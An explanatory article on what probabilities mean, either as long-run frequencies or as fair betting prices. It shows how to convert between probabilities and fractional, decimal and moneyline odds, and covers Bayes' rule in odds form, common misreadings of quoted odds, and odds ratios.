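# Probability as long-run frequency or fair betting price, and converting between probabilities and odds

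## What do a probability, a bet and a pair of odds each say?

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is. A fair die has a probability of 1/6, or about 17%, of showing a six, and a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is using the same scale. Bookmakers and gamblers usually express the same information as odds, which are a ratio, so a horse with a 20% chance of winning is "4 to 1 against". Converting between the two is simple arithmetic, but people disagree about what a probability means. Some think it describes how often a thing happens, while others think it is the price at which a bet on the thing would favour neither side.

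People quoted odds before there was a theory of probability. Historians usually date the start of the probability calculus to 1654, when Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal exchanged letters about games of chance. In *The Language of Chance*, Bellhouse and Franklin (1997) studied how earlier English writers used words such as "lots" and "chance", and odds such as "twenty to one". They concluded that English speakers understood quoted odds well by the mid-sixteenth century, and that people were probably working out simple probabilities as early as Chaucer's time, in the fourteenth. When a lord in Shakespeare's *Henry IV, Part 2* says that coming out of a dangerous venture alive was "ten to one", the audience could understand him without knowing any mathematics.

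You can throw a fair die again and again under much the same conditions, but a horse race, with its particular opponents and ground, is run only once. Suppose an imaginary horse, Harbour Light, is running in the 3.30 at Newcastle next Saturday, and somebody who follows racing gives it a 20% chance of winning.

### The scale and its three rules

The usual modern form of probability theory comes from the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published it in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives his rules in symbols. In words, no probability is negative, anything certain to happen has probability 1, and if two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

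The die must land on one of its six faces, so their probabilities add up to 1, and if the die is fair each face has probability 1/6. An even number means a two, a four or a six, and no throw can show more than one of these, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. Probabilities can be added this way only when the outcomes exclude each other. Adding 3/6 for "an odd number" to 3/6 for "a number less than four" would make "an odd number or a number less than four" certain, because the sum counts one and three twice. Subtracting the extra 2/6 gives the correct probability, 4/6, for the faces one, two, three and five.

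The probability that something doesn't happen is 1 minus the probability that it does, so Harbour Light has an 80% chance of losing. If another horse in the race has a 15% chance of winning, the chance that one of the two wins is 35%, ignoring dead heats.

The choice of 1 as the top of the probability scale is largely a convention. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, compares it to weighing iron in kilograms instead of pounds. A scale from 0 to 100, which percentages use, works just as well. The existence of a maximum is less trivial, because nothing can be more likely than certain, whereas a length or a weight can always be greater.

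The rules do not supply the starting numbers. A loaded die that shows a six half the time and each other face one time in ten obeys all three rules, just as a fair die does. The rules also don't settle whether Harbour Light's chance is 20% or 2%. A "fair" die is by definition one whose faces all have the same probability, and Yap (2022) stresses in *Why Read “Probability, Statistics and Truth” by Richard von Mises Now* that talking about a fair die does not yet commit the speaker to any actual die being fair. According to Richard von Mises, the mathematician whose book Yap discusses, only a long series of throws can establish that an actual die is fair. Choosing the starting numbers requires some idea of what a probability is, and bets are a good way to approach that question.

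### Stake, profit, return and expected value

The explanatory notes to the United Kingdom's *Gambling Act 2005* describe betting, in broad terms, as staking money or other value on the outcome of a doubtful issue. A bet can be on a race or competition, the likelihood of anything occurring or not occurring, or whether something is true. It can even be on a race that has already finished, so the outcome need only be in doubt to the people betting.

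The stake is the amount the bettor risks, and the profit is what the bettor gains by winning. The return is the total the bettor collects after a win, which is the profit plus the stake. In an example from Newcastle Racecourse's *Horse Racing Betting Guide* (2025), a bettor who puts £10 on a winning horse at odds of 2/1 makes £20 profit and gets a return of £30. British odds of this kind give the ratio of profit to stake. Great British Racing's *Understanding the odds* explains that a winning bet at 4/1 earns four units of profit for each unit staked, and the stake is returned as well. At 5/2, a stake of two units earns five.

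To judge whether a bet is a good one, a bettor needs to combine these amounts with the probabilities. Expected value does this: multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability, then add up the results. The simplest bet to try it on is a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. For Harbour Light the sum is

0.2 × £1 + 0.8 × £0 = 20p.

So the ticket is worth 20p on average, though no such ticket ever pays 20p. This average weights each possible payment by its probability, so it makes sense even for a race that is run only once. A £1 ticket on the die showing a six is worth 1/6 of a pound, or about 16.7p.

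If an event has probability *p*, a ticket that pays £1 if it happens is worth £*p*, so the ticket's worth in pence is the probability in per cent. In one exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person who is 80% confident of rain can pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The ticket is worth 80p to that person, so buying it brings an expected gain of 10p. At a price of 90p, buying it would bring an expected loss of 10p, and the person would do better to sell the ticket.

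Tickets also make the addition rule seem less arbitrary. Take a ticket that pays £1 if either Harbour Light or the 15% horse wins. It pays the same amount in the same circumstances as two separate tickets, one on each horse. If the separate tickets are worth 20p and 15p, it would be odd to value the combined one at anything other than 35p. Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, gives the example of an election in which three of the candidates are sages. A ticket on "a sage will win" must be worth the same as the three tickets on the individual sages together, because they are the same goods described differently.

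### How a 20p ticket and odds of 4 to 1 describe the same bet

A ticket price and a pair of odds can describe the same bet. The ticket's £1 is the total return, including the stake, while odds give the profit relative to the stake. If one person buys a £1 ticket on Harbour Light for 20p and another stakes 20p on her at 4 to 1, each receives £1 if she wins, of which 80p is profit, and loses 20p if she doesn't.

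| | Harbour Light wins | Harbour Light loses |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a £1 ticket for 20p | Collects £1 after paying 20p: 80p better off | Collects nothing: 20p worse off |
| Stakes 20p at 4 to 1 | Gets 80p profit and the 20p stake back: 80p better off | Loses the stake: 20p worse off |

Both people risk 20p to gain 80p. At a probability of 20%, the expected value is 0.2 × 80p − 0.8 × 20p = 16p − 16p = 0, so the bet favours neither side. The size of the bet doesn't change this, because risking £1 to gain £4 is equivalent to buying five of the tickets, and risking £5 to gain £20 is equivalent to buying twenty-five.

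"4 to 1 against" has a second sense, which gives the same figures when the price is fair. Odds against an event are the ratio of the chance that it doesn't happen to the chance that it does. Harbour Light has an 80% chance of losing and a 20% chance of winning, and 80 to 20 is 4 to 1. A fair die has five faces that aren't a six and one that is, so the odds are 5 to 1 against rolling a six. Odds in favour are the same ratio reversed, 1 to 4 for the horse and 1 to 5 for the die. On a bookmaker's board the two senses give somewhat different figures, because the bookmaker makes a living by offering less profit than the chances alone would justify.

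Jeffrey writes odds in favour, with the amount at risk first. In his example, someone who gives odds of 1:9 that there was once life on Mars thinks that risking one dollar to gain nine favours neither party. The same person would think one dollar the right price for a ticket worth ten dollars if there was life and nothing if there was not. The probability is the amount at risk divided by the whole sum at issue, which is one dollar out of ten here, or 1/10, and 20p out of £1 for Harbour Light.

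Whoever sells the Harbour Light ticket receives 20p and must pay out £1 if Harbour Light wins. The seller is risking 80p to gain 20p if she loses, which is the same position as buying, for 80p, a ticket that pays £1 if she loses. British bookmakers use the word "on" when they quote odds for an event that is more likely than not, so they call risking 80p to gain 20p "4 to 1 on" and write it 1/4.

### What the 20% might mean

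None of this arithmetic depends on what a probability is. There are two main ways to understand the number.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases, in a long run or a defined class, in which the event happens. On the fair-price reading, it is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the event. Philosophers have proposed other readings. The classical reading defines probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, the evidential reading as how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and the propensity reading as a physical tendency of the thing itself.

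A probability of 1/6 for throwing a six is easy to interpret on either of the two main readings. As a frequency, it means that about a sixth of throws over a long run show a six. As a price, it means that about 16.7p is the fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the next throw is a six. Suppose someone buys a ticket on each of 600 throws. The tickets cost about £100 in all, and roughly a hundred of them win, paying roughly £100. If sixes came up much more often than that, the buyer would be getting a bargain, and if they came up much less often, the seller would. Understandably, people who think mainly about dice, or about insurance and medicine, where cases number in the thousands, see little need to distinguish the readings. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, allowed that in ordinary speech "probability" often means proportion. He thought that saying the probability of recovering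 from smallpox is three-quarters simply means that three-quarters of smallpox cases recover.

Harbour Light is a harder case. The 3.30 on Saturday takes place once, so the share of such races that she wins will be 1 or 0, not 20%. Racing people deal with this by imagining that the race is repeated. According to Newcastle Racecourse, odds of 10/1 mean that if the race were run eleven times the horse would win once, and by the same reckoning Harbour Light at 4/1 would win one race in five. This is a helpful way to picture the size of the chance, but it explains the 20% in terms of four or more races that nobody will ever run. It is also unclear what would have to differ between the races, since five reruns alike in every detail might well have the same winner each time.

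The alternative is to count races that did take place. One could count Harbour Light's own past races, every race at Newcastle over the same distance, or all the horses in the last ten years that started at 4/1, and there is no reason to expect the same share of wins in each. The set of cases counted is called the reference class, and a single horse belongs to many reference classes. Von Mises met the same difficulty with life insurance. In a certain large group of insured men, a fraction 0.011 had died in their forty-first year, and he accepted this as a probability for the group. But he called it "utter nonsense", in the words that Yap quotes, to apply the figure to one member, "Mr. X", who also belongs to other groups with other death rates. He would presumably object to the 20% for Harbour Light too.

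The fair-price reading avoids this problem with the horse. A probability of 20% means that someone is equally willing to buy or sell the £1 ticket at 20p, which is possible even if the race happens only once, or if it finished an hour ago and that person hasn't heard the result. The drawback is that the probability now depends on whose price it is. A stable hand who has watched Harbour Light work all week may price the ticket at 30p while a visitor prices it at 10p, and on this reading each figure is a correct report of that person's price, whatever happens on Saturday.

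People who interpret probability as long-run frequency and people who interpret it as a fair betting price may still make the same bets. *Probability interpretations*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, uses the 2016 American presidential election as its example of a one-off event. In June of that year, a ticket that cost $1 and paid $20 if Hillary Clinton won looked like a bargain. A frequentist might gladly have bought one, while denying that the reasoning behind the purchase was rigorous enough for a scientific journal. Ramsey, who studied degrees of belief, suspected that the statisticians and logicians of his day were using the word "probability" for different things.

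## How do you convert odds to a probability and back?

The conversion between odds and probabilities is the same whether probability means long-run frequency or fair betting price, and in both cases it starts from a bet that breaks even. For now, we assume that the odds are fair, meaning no bookmaker has trimmed them to make a profit, and that we know whether they are odds for or against the event.

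### The break-even formula

Suppose a bettor risks an amount *Y* to gain a profit of *X* on an event with probability *p*. The bettor gains *X* with probability *p* and loses *Y* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected value of the bet is *pX* − (1 − *p*)*Y*. The bet breaks even when this is zero, that is, when

*pX* = (1 − *p*)*Y*.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *pX* = *Y* − *pY*. Adding *pY* to both sides gives *p*(*X* + *Y*) = *Y*, so

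*p* = *Y* / (*X* + *Y*).

At 4 to 1 against, *X* is 4 and *Y* is 1, which gives 1/5, or Harbour Light's 20%. At 5/2 the formula gives 2/7, or 28.6%.

Bayes proved in *An Essay Towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763) that the ratio of an event's probability to the probability of its failure equals the ratio of a person's loss if it fails to their gain if it happens. In his proof, the person holds what is in effect a ticket, a claim to a sum *N* that is worth *P* beforehand. They lose *P* if the event fails and gain *N* − *P* if it happens. With a £1 prize and a ticket worth 20p, the loss is 20p and the gain is 80p, so the two probabilities are in the ratio 20 to 80. The proof is short because Bayes had already defined a probability as the value of such a claim divided by the value of the prize.

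To go from a probability to odds, divide both sides of the break-even equation by *pY*:

*X* / *Y* = (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The odds against an event with probability *p* are (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1. For a 20% chance, this is 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Writing the percentages against and for the event side by side and cancelling any common factor is often easier. A 35% chance is 65 to 35 against, which is 13 to 7, or about 1.86 to 1.

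Odds in favour are the reciprocal of the odds against, *p*/(1 − *p*). Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper made public decades after his death, defined "the odds" as this ratio, so "5:2 on" means odds of 5/2. To get back to a probability, divide the odds in favour by one plus the odds. Odds of 5/2 give 2.5/3.5, or 71.4%, and odds of 1/4 give 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

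Probabilities can't exceed 1, but odds have no upper limit. A 99% chance is odds of 99 to 1 in favour, and a 99.9% chance is 999 to 1. For rare events, the odds in favour and the probability are nearly equal. For example, a probability of 0.0100 is odds of 1/99, or about 0.0101. For likely events, they differ widely. An 80% chance is four times as large as a 20% chance, but its odds in favour are sixteen times as large (4 compared with 1/4).

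### Fractional, decimal and moneyline odds

Bookmakers print odds in several formats, all of which describe the same two amounts, the profit and the stake.

Fractional odds, the traditional British and Irish format, show the profit over the stake. The probability is the bottom number divided by the sum of the two, so 4/1 gives 1/5 and 6/4 gives 4/10, or 40%. Whelan (2026) notes in his lecture slides, *Basics of Betting Markets*, that people say 3/2 rather than "1.5 to 1", and that bettors often call 4/7 "7/4 on". A winning £7 bet at 4/7 earns £4, and the probability is 7/11, or 63.6%.

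Converting a probability to fractional odds can give a fraction that no bookmaker uses. The 35% chance above becomes 13/7, and the nearest usual price is 15/8, which corresponds to 34.8%. Cortis, in *Expected Values and Variances in Bookmaker Payouts*, cites a count of only 88 different odds in British horse-race betting between 2001 and 2006.

Decimal odds, common in continental Europe and Australia, give the total return for each unit staked. They include the stake, so they are always one more than the fractional odds worked out as a number: 4/1 becomes 5.00 and 6/4 becomes 2.50. If *D* stands for the decimal odds, the conversion is

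*p* = 1/*D* and *D* = 1/*p*.

This is the same as the break-even formula, because a stake of *Y* returns *X* + *Y*, and *D* is that return divided by *Y*. For the £1 ticket on Harbour Light, which costs 20p, *D* is £1 divided by 20p, or 5.

Whelan prefers decimal odds because they make it easy to see how often a bettor must win to break even. Someone who makes many one-unit bets at odds *D* and wins a fraction *f* of them gets back *fD* per bet on average, and so breaks even when *f* is 1/*D*. He used to ask his students for the expected payout of a bet, and when the decimal odds were 5, many answered 5, which is the payout only if the bet wins. If the chance of winning is 20%, the expected payout is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as the stake.

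Rounding causes small errors. Cortis notes that no decimal price corresponds to exactly 75%, because 1/0.75 is 1.333 repeating. A bookmaker who rounds this to 1.33 is quoting odds that correspond to about 75.2%.

American bookmakers use moneyline odds, which are built around 100 dollars and carry a plus or minus sign. A positive figure is the profit on a $100 stake. At +400 the bettor risks 100 to gain 400, so the probability is 100/(400 + 100), or 20%. A negative figure is the stake needed to make a $100 profit. At −400 the bettor risks 400 to gain 100, and the probability is 400/(400 + 100), or 80%. In general, leaving the sign out of the arithmetic,

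for +*A*: *p* = 100 / (*A* + 100)

for −*B*: *p* = *B* / (*B* + 100).

A probability *p* below 50% converts to a moneyline price of +100 × (1 − *p*)/*p*, and one above 50% converts to −100 × *p*/(1 − *p*). At exactly 50%, the formulas give +100 and −100, and bookmakers may print either. No moneyline price lies between −100 and +100.

Whelan calls this system "an abomination", but teaches it because the American market is growing. His example is a baseball game with Toronto at +104 and Baltimore at −122. These prices convert to probabilities of 49.0% and 55.0%, which add up to 104% because bookmakers include a margin. For a positive moneyline price, the decimal odds are the price divided by 100, plus 1. For a negative price, they are 100 divided by the price without its minus sign, plus 1. This gives decimal odds of 2.04 for Toronto and 1.82 for Baltimore.

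Cortis also describes three formats that are popular mainly in Asia. Hong Kong odds are decimal odds minus one, and Indonesian odds are moneyline odds divided by 100, so Harbour Light is 4 in both. Her Malaysian odds are −0.25, meaning that a bettor must stake a quarter of a unit to gain one unit.

| Probability | Odds in favour | Fractional | Decimal | Moneyline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9/1 | 10.00 | +900 |
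| 20% | 1 to 4 | 4/1 | 5.00 | +400 |
| 33.3% | 1 to 2 | 2/1 | 3.00 | +200 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1/1 (evens) | 2.00 | +100 or −100 |
| 66.7% | 2 to 1 | 1/2 (2 to 1 on) | 1.50 | −200 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1/4 (4 to 1 on) | 1.25 | −400 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1/9 (9 to 1 on) | 1.11 | −900 |

The 33.3% and 66.7% rows stand for exactly one-third and two-thirds, and 1.11 is rounded from 1.111. Going from a 20% chance to an 80% chance inverts the fractional odds and changes the sign of the moneyline odds. Decimal odds have no such obvious symmetry, and they change very unevenly. They fall from 10.00 to 5.00 as the probability rises from 10% to 20%, but only from 1.25 to 1.11 as it rises from 80% to 90%.

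### Combining two bets

Suppose a bettor wants Harbour Light to win at 4/1 and a horse in a race at another course to win, also at 4/1. If the result of one race has no bearing on the other, the events are independent, and the probability that both horses win is the product of their separate probabilities, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The odds against both winning are therefore 96 to 4, or 24 to 1. An easy mistake is to multiply the odds, which gives 16 to 1.

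A £1 stake on Harbour Light returns £5 if she wins. The bettor puts the whole £5 on the second horse, and if that wins too, the bet returns £25, a profit of £24. Multiplying 4 by 4 counts only the £16 won by staking the first race's £4 profit on the second race. It misses the £4 profit itself and the £4 won by staking the original £1 again. Decimal odds already include the stake, so they can be multiplied directly to give 5.00 × 5.00 = 25.00, and subtracting 1 gives 24/1. A bettor who accepted 16/1 would lose 32p on average for every £1 staked, since 0.04 × £16 − 0.96 × £1 = −£0.32.

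Bookmakers call a bet of this kind with several parts an accumulator. Whelan shows that a one-unit bet on five winners, each at decimal odds *D*, returns *D*⁵ units. At 5.00 each, that is 3,125 units, or fractional odds of 3,124/1. The parts can have different odds. In August 2014 one bookmaker offered Real Madrid at 1.05 and Manchester City at 1.86 to win their matches, and Cortis multiplies these to get 1.953 for both teams to win.

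Multiplying the quoted odds works only if the events are independent. Otherwise the second probability has to be the chance of the second event given that the first happens, a rule that Bayes also proved. Whelan mentions bets that Manchester City will win and that their striker Erling Haaland will score two goals. Two goals from Haaland make a win more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that City have a 60% chance of winning and Haaland has a 15% chance of scoring twice, rising to 22% in matches that City win. Multiplying 60% by 15% gives 9%, or about 10 to 1 against. The correct figure is 60% of 22%, which is 13.2%, or about 6.6 to 1 against.

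For two rivals in the same race, the addition rule applies instead. If one is 3/1 and the other 4/1, the chances are 25% and 20%, so there is a 45% chance that one of them wins. The odds against are 55 to 45, or 11 to 9. Adding the odds themselves does not work, because 7/1 would imply a 12.5% chance that one of them wins, which is less than either horse's chance alone.

The bettor can make the 11 to 9 bet by putting 25p on the 3/1 horse and 20p on the 4/1 horse. Either winner returns £1, so the bettor risks 45p to gain 55p. Bettors call this way of splitting a stake "Dutching". Splitting the 45p equally between the horses would also be a fair bet, but it would return 90p if the 3/1 horse won and £1.12½ if the 4/1 horse did.

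### Why odds are useful for weighing evidence

For adding up the chances of rival horses, probabilities are plainly more convenient than odds. Odds are more convenient when new evidence arrives. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, so the odds in favour are 1 to 99. Then some evidence turns up that is nine times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are

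(1 to 99) × 9 = 9 to 99,

and the probability is 9/(9 + 99), or 8.3%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 claims of this sort, 10 are true and 990 are false. Suppose the evidence appears for 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so it is nine times as likely to appear for a true claim. It then appears for 9 true claims and 99 false ones, so 9 of the 108 claims with the evidence are true.

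This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds before the evidence are the prior odds, and the odds after it are the posterior odds. Statisticians call the number that connects them the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The more familiar form of the rule multiplies the prior probability of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. The result is the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence. The probability that the claim is false has a similar formula with the same divisor. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds and cancels the divisor (108/1,000 in the example), so you don't have to calculate it.

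MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Bayesian Updating* (2022) apply the rule to Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder that often affects the eyes. About one person in 15,000 has it, so the prior odds are 1 to 14,999. At least one of the typical eye features appears in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, so the posterior odds for someone with such a feature are 10 to 14,999, a probability of about 1 in 1,500.

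The same likelihood ratio can be used to update the odds of disease for patients with very different starting chances. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview of such tests, gives an example with a likelihood ratio of 10.3 for a positive result and 0.3 for a negative one. If a patient has a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, a positive result multiplies the odds to 10.3 to 4, which is a 72% chance. A negative result makes them 0.3 to 4, or 7%. For a patient who started at 1%, the same positive result gives odds of 10.3 to 99, or 9.4%.

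A common mistake is to multiply the probability, rather than the odds, by the likelihood ratio. In the first example this gives 9 × 1% = 9%, close enough to the correct 8.3% that the error might go unnoticed. Starting from 20%, it gives an impossible 180%, whereas multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 9 gives 9 to 4, or 69%. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, an article on clinical diagnosis, states the rule loosely as pre-test probability times likelihood ratio. The article also includes the fair complaint that scientists and laboratory staff are used to percentages and find converting to and from odds a nuisance.

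Converting to odds is more worthwhile when there are several pieces of evidence. Turing illustrated this with a man whose cause of death is unknown, using figures that he admitted were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Two-thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men, so learning that this man died in bed multiplies the odds by 8/3, to 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. Turing then supposed that the man's father had died of heart failure, which multiplies the odds by 2.4, and that his bedroom was on the ground floor, which multiplies them by 10. Together the three facts multiply the prior odds by 64, giving 16 to 1 on, or about 94%.

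Multiplying the ratios like this requires the facts to be independent once the cause of death is known. If ground-floor bedrooms were common among men whose fathers had died of heart failure, whatever the sons themselves died of, Turing's calculation would count some of the same evidence twice.

Turing called each multiplier a "factor". According to a paper that the US National Security Agency released in 2011, he might not have chosen such an intuitive name if he had known the statisticians' term "likelihood" in 1940. The statistician I. J. Good later introduced the term "Bayes factor" and gave Turing the credit, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) recounts.

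### Log-odds

Codebreakers sometimes had to multiply thousands of factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, and the log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the odds in its favour. Turing multiplied these logarithms by ten and called the unit a deciban, after the town of Banbury. Dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans in favour of heart failure, the father's death adds 3.8 and the ground-floor bedroom adds 10, for a total of 18.1. The prior odds of 1 to 4 are −6 decibans, which brings the total to 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour.

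Even odds have log-odds of zero, and chances of 20% and 80% are the same distance from zero on opposite sides. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, someone starts at 50% and receives five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, in smaller and smaller steps, although each piece of evidence moves the log-odds by the same amount. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away on the log-odds scale, so no finite amount of evidence can move someone to them or away from them. Log-odds contain the same information as the probability, but according to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), some statisticians prefer them because they are easier to interpret and make computer arithmetic more stable.

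## How can the same quoted odds be read in different ways?

To convert odds into a probability, you have to know whether they are for or against the event, and people who quote odds often don't say. They also swap words such as "in" and "to", which changes the probability. Some of these errors are too small to matter, but others make an unlikely event look likely.

### Against or in favour

Suppose somebody says the odds of a football team winning are 2 to 1. Bookmakers quote odds against, so a regular bettor will take this to mean a 33.3% chance. Statisticians usually quote odds in favour, so a statistician may take it to mean 66.7%. Ramsey linked a belief of 1/3 with a bet of 2 to 1, which makes sense only under the bookmakers' convention, where the believer risks one unit to gain two.

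The two readings add up to 100%, so they agree only at evens (1 to 1) and are furthest apart when the odds are long. Long odds seldom mislead anyone, because nobody who hears "a million to 1" about a lottery jackpot thinks the jackpot is almost certain. Mistakes are more likely when both readings are plausible, as with a football team at "6 to 4", which has a 40% chance if those are the odds against it and a 60% chance if they are the odds in its favour.

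Odds can be misread when the writer doesn't say whether they are for or against an event. In 2014 the *New York Times* put the "odds" of a Republican takeover of the US Senate at 74 percent. Ron Wasserstein, then executive director of the American Statistical Association, objected in Sense About Science USA's *Odds or Probability?* (2014) that 74% is a probability, and that the odds were about 3 to 1. That is correct for odds in favour, since 74 to 26 is roughly 2.85 to 1. But someone used to betting on horses would read "3 to 1" as odds against, meaning a 25% chance, and conclude that the Republicans would probably fail.

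British bettors add "on" to show that the odds are in favour of an event rather than against it, so "Harbour Light is 4 to 1 on" means she has an 80% chance of winning. But "on" can also just introduce the horse being bet on, as in "the odds on Harbour Light are 4 to 1", which means she has a 20% chance.

Writing the odds as a fraction can add to the confusion. As a probability, 1/5 is 20%. On a British bookmaker's board, it is a price of 5 to 1 on, which corresponds to a probability of 83.3%. A statistician who writes odds in favour as a single number might use 1/5 for odds of 1 to 5, which correspond to 16.7%. OpenStax's *What Are the Odds?*, part of a free mathematics textbook, avoids this ambiguity by reserving fractions, decimals and percentages for probabilities and colons for odds.

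### "1 in 5", "1 to 5" and "5 for 1"

"1 in 5" means one success among five cases altogether, which is 20%. "1 to 5" in favour means one success for every five failures, or one in six cases, which is 16.7%.

Payouts can also be quoted as "5 to 1" or "5 for 1", which mean different things. A winning £1 bet at "5 to 1" returns £6 including the stake, so it breaks even at a 16.7% chance of winning. At "5 for 1" the same bet returns only £5 in all and breaks even at 20%, which makes "5 for 1" the same as decimal odds of 5.00.

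A reader who commented on Wasserstein's article had seen a local betting business's website offer 6.5 for 1, which is the same as 5.5 to 1, for picking three football winners out of three. Someone guessing, with an even chance on each match, gets all three right one time in eight, so the average return is 6.5/8, or about 81 cents for each dollar staked. A customer who read the offer as 6.5 to 1 would expect 7.5/8, or about 94 cents, and would greatly underestimate the average loss.

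The difference between "1 in *N*" and "1 to *N*" shrinks quickly as *N* grows.

| *N* | "1 in *N*" | "1 to *N*" in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0000999999% |

The two readings differ by 1/*N* − 1/(*N* + 1), which simplifies to 1/(*N*(*N* + 1)). The difference is 1/6, or nearly 17 percentage points, at *N* = 2 and about one in a trillion at *N* = 1,000,000. Lesser (2013), in *The Odds of Academic Usage of Statistics Terms in Everyday Contexts*, suggested that when *N* is above 70 the difference is probably too small to affect whether or how anyone plays a lottery. At *N* = 70, the two probabilities are 1.43% and 1.41%.

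### What lotteries call odds

North Dakota Lottery's *Powerball* page gives the chance of winning any prize in Powerball, an American lottery, in two forms. It is written as "Overall Odds: 1:24.87" near the top and "Overall Odds: 1 in 24.87" below the table of prizes. Read strictly, the first is odds in favour, equivalent to a probability of 3.87%, while the second is a probability of 4.02%.

The official rules show which reading is right. According to the South Carolina Education Lottery's *South Carolina Powerball Game Rules* (2021), 11,750,538 of the 292,201,338 possible combinations win a prize. Dividing the total by the number of winning combinations gives 24.87, so the probability is 1 in 24.87 and the true odds are 23.87 to 1 against. The rules label the column "Probability" but print the figure with a colon, as 1:24.8671. The Pennsylvania Lottery avoids the problem by listing the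 same numbers as "chances of winning", with "in" instead of a colon.

Players can also mistake which event a figure describes. North Dakota's table gives 1 in 38 for matching the red ball, although there are only 26 red numbers. The 1 in 38 is the chance of matching the red ball and none of the white ones. The chance of matching the red ball at all is 1 in 26, but some plays that match it also match white numbers and so appear in other rows.

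In everyday English, "odds" often just means "likelihood". Fortune (2023) reported that the odds of winning the Powerball jackpot were 1 in 292.2 million. It then said that the odds "were pretty good" that a recent drawing would have no winner, because players had chosen only a little over 20% of the possible combinations. According to Data Science Central, Fulton and colleagues surveyed eight online dictionaries and found that they defined probability in much the same way but gave inconsistent definitions of odds.

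Lesser replied to the same researchers, who had criticised the Texas Lottery for its use of the word "odds". He thought the lottery might well know that the usage was technically wrong but assume that most players wouldn't notice, or that the five-syllable "probability" sounds too academic. He considered other misunderstandings more harmful, such as the belief that some numbers are "hot". He is surely right about jackpots, but the wording matters more for something like a scratchcard with 1 winning ticket in 4. A player who read "1:4" as odds in favour would think the chance was 20% instead of 25%.

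### High, long and short odds

When people say there are "high odds" of rain, they usually mean that rain is likely. To a bettor, high odds are a large price, such as 50/1, which a bookmaker offers on something unlikely. Bettors more often call the odds on an unlikely event "long" and the odds on a likelier one "short", and these words are fairly unlikely to be misunderstood. If Harbour Light's price "shortens" from 4/1 to 3/1, the corresponding chance rises from 20% to 25%.

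Reports of changing odds are harder to interpret. Suppose a newspaper says that Harbour Light's odds have doubled. If her price has gone from 4 to 1 against to 8 to 1 against, her chance has fallen from 20% to 11.1%. If the writer means odds in favour, they have gone from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, and her chance has risen to 33.3%. If the writer is using "odds" loosely to mean probability, her chance has risen to 40%.

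### Odds ratios and risk ratios

Confusing doubled odds with a doubled probability is a common mistake in medicine, where researchers often compare how often something happens in two groups. The risk ratio is the probability in one group divided by the probability in the other, and the odds ratio is the same calculation using the odds in favour. For the chances of 80% and 20% compared earlier, the risk ratio is 4 and the odds ratio is 16.

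Wasserstein gave a simplified example in which 18 of 20 patients lose weight on diet A and 16 of 20 lose weight on diet B. The probabilities are 90% and 80%, so the risk ratio is 1.125. The odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Patients on diet A are 12.5% more likely to lose weight, but a reader who mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio would think they were 125% more likely.

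If *p* is the probability in the first group and *q* the probability in the second, the two measures are related as follows:

odds ratio = (*p*/*q*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*).

The first factor is the risk ratio. When the event is rare in both groups, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q* are both close to 1, so the second factor has little effect. When the event is common, the second factor pushes the odds ratio further from 1 than the risk ratio. Cummings makes both points in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*. An odds ratio of 0.6 can therefore describe anything from a large reduction in risk to a slight one.

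| Chance in the comparison group | Chance in the other group if the odds ratio is 0.6 | Reduction in the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 40% |
| 20% | 13.0% | 35% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 6% |

Many researchers still use odds ratios because they analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, a method that estimates the effects of several factors at once. It assumes that each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which means multiplying the odds by a fixed number, the odds ratio. Cummings also notes that odds ratios are symmetrical. In the diet example, the odds ratio is 2.25 for losing weight and 1/2.25 for failing to lose weight. With risk ratios, the size of the apparent benefit depends on which outcome the researcher counts, since patients on diet A are 1.125 times as likely to succeed and half as likely to fail.

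### The catheterisation study

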